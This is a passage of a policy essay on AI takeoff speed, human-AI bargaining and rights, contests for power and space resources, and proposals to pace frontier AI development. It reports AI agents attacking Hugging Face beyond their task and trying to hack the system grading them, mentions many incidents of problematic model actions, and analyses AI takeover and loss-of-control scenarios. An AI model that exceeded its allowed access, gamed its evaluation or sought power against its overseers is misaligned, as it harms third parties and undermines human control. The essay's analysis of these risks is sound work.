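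*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein, starts with AIs that have no legal rights. It describes their relationship with humans as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Humans can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, and the AI knows it. Promising to treat AIs kindly would not help much, because they would have no reason to believe the promise. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides would gain from each trade, and the expectation of many more would give each something to lose by attacking.

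In the bargaining model, future trade raises the value of peace. The AI that feared a 5 per cent risk from a rival would prefer peace again if trade with humans added a little over 4 per cent to what it had. An AI not much more capable than people might easily gain that much, but a superintelligence might not, and by then its property rights would have helped it accumulate the resources for a war. Such rights are therefore more promising early in a slow takeoff than at the end of a fast one.

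Salib (2026) also argues, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, that an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor faces much the same danger as the humans who built it, since the successor might have different goals. If self-improvement is an insignificant path to catastrophe, he warns, concentrating on it could lead people to overlook more important ones. On his argument, the AI side of the contest consists of generations with conflicting interests. The argument is weaker while companies decide what their AIs work on, and it doesn't apply to an AI that has learned how to make successors it can trust.

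### A contest for power

An AI can have reason to seek a decisive strategic advantage even when nothing is scarce. In the model, when resources are so plentiful that the AI would have almost all it wants whether or not it fights, it fights if its chance of losing is smaller than the risk from a rival. It seeks power to protect what it already has. States and companies can reason the same way about one another and use AI to act on that reasoning.

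The faster AI improves, the more a lead matters. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles every year, its AI is about 19 per cent more capable than the rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, which might let a government, a company or one branch of a government escape the checks that now limit it. Even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict, because a country that expects to be helpless within a year has a reason to act before then.

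Anthropic's two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 present the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian states. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their large advantage in compute lets them do so. This framing makes clear that it matters what kind of state wins. The possibility that the leading side loses control of its own AI gets much less attention, although a race makes that more likely by leaving less time for precautions.

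Thinking only about power also draws attention away from side effects. An AI or a country could ruin the climate with waste heat and factories without trying to defeat anyone.

### Claims in space

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. The examples they list include decisions about races to grab resources beyond the Earth, new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and digital beings whose welfare might matter morally.

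One per cent of the Sun's output is about 22 million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A country that captured it would have far more energy than any other country without invading anyone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space but does not clearly settle who owns what they extract there. An early start could also matter a great deal. If two fleets of mining machines double every year and one began five years before the other, the earlier fleet will hold about 97 per cent of the material when it runs out.

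A contest over a fixed stock of resources can therefore return on a larger scale, this time with humans on several sides. It should be easier to agree on shares now, while nobody can reach most of the material or knows who will get there first. But an agreement is only useful if someone can still enforce it afterwards, and a treaty among human governments would not bind an AI that had defeated humanity.

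### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is a party to any contest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, which can go no faster than people, organisations and laws change. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because what an AI can do depends on what people connect it to. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work.

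*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* supports the point about adoption by listing obstacles between a better model and an automated economy, including court cases, compliance rules, old computer systems and political resistance. Commercial pressure does not remove these obstacles. Some researchers also think the feedback loop itself is less new than others suggest. John Thickstun of Cornell University says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that developers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next.

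This is a good account of why most executives have seen little change in productivity so far. It is less convincing for AI companies, which can use a new model on the day they finish training it. An AI can also do harm without being widely adopted. In mid-2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, concedes that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had given its agents too much access and too little supervision. That is a fair diagnosis, but companies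 in a race may not do better.

Their recommendations follow from the forecast of slow adoption. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers making no mistakes. If the real danger is a sudden superintelligence, however, resilience may not be enough, because society may be unable to recover.

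### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors published a warning about an intelligence explosion. The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI. They report that in August AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

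The growth is striking, but the share does not measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the old work instantly and did not help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is more direct evidence.

According to the warning, a year of today's progress might one day take about five weeks. By the calculation in Dong's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research and the return to research stayed near 1.2 to 1.9. Those returns come from past data on three areas of AI research, and they may fall if experiment compute stops growing. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that, according to the warning, an explosion is far from certain and could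 be hindered by limited compute, hard-to-automate work, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless want governments to act before the uncertainty is resolved, because once an explosion begins "the window for action may close". Their argument holds even if an explosion is unlikely, as long as the chance is substantial and the preparations would take longer than the explosion itself.

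### Preparing for a fast takeoff and correcting a slow one

In AI 2027's scenario, nine months separate a superhuman coder from superintelligence. A legislature can spend longer than that on one bill. If takeoff is fast, people will have only the laws, inspectors and emergency powers that exist when it begins.

Chan and colleagues propose auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving and how companies divide their research spending. They want governments to be able to shut down dangerous experiments, and companies to do risky research on isolated networks. They also ask states to clarify in advance how deterrence would work during an intelligence explosion, so that one country does not misread another's actions and attack.

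A slow takeoff leaves time to correct mistakes. Regulators can see what one generation of AI does wrong before the next arrives, courts can decide who pays for the damage, and companies can fix their methods. This works only if outsiders learn about failures. According to Olson, OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known real-world harm. Compulsory reporting could let others learn from these incidents, not only the company concerned.

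A gradual takeoff can still be too fast for this. Christiano defended the gradual view for years, but in September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to work on that risk.

Some measures make sense whether takeoff is fast or slow. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, found sharp disagreement about how likely an explosion is, but concluded that the possibility of a major strategic surprise already justified preparation. The research organisation RAND advises the United States to keep its options open while the path to superintelligence is uncertain. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, includes technology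 to verify possible agreements, better knowledge of who has how much compute, and emergency plans. People who see AI as a normal technology could support much of this, since inspection and emergency planning make society more resilient. The serious disagreement is over measures that would have serious downsides if no explosion came, above all slowing AI down.

### A slowdown that others can check

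In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone under present competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the companies, as Salib and Goldstein apply it to humans and AI. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

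Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company work out how fast it can safely improve its AI and promise not to go faster. It allows an exception if keeping the promise would put the company behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but every company tends to think its rivals are careless, so somebody else has to judge whether the competitor really is less cautious.

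Amodei's first step is therefore to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic committed to this step alone. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would help where the law now makes coordination difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. Amodei thinks spending one or two extra years on making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk.

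At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law that would include speed limits against full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic adopted a small version on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days.

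A waiting period has more effect the faster the takeoff is. The table shows how many generations of AI could follow one another in a year if the wait simply adds to the time each generation takes.

| Time per generation without a wait | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
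| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

At a pace of three generations a year, the 14-day wait slows a company's progress by about a tenth at most, and by less in practice because people and older models keep working. If generations took a day, the wait would prevent more than nine tenths of them. It would also rule out growth to infinity at a finite date, which requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero. However, it does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and it does not stop a company that refuses to wait.

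Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

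In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A limit that held everyone to the same pace would also protect its lead. This is a reason for public authorities to set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

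The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but the companies have not agreed to slow down.

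AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* answers the common objection that China would overtake a slower America. It argues that US domestic limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This effect lasts only while Chinese companies are behind and learning from American work. After that, a slowdown requires an agreement and inspectors who can detect cheating in time. If a country cheats for two months before anyone notices, its AI becomes about 12 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, but four times as capable if it doubles every month. Inspectors therefore need to be at work before progress becomes that fast.
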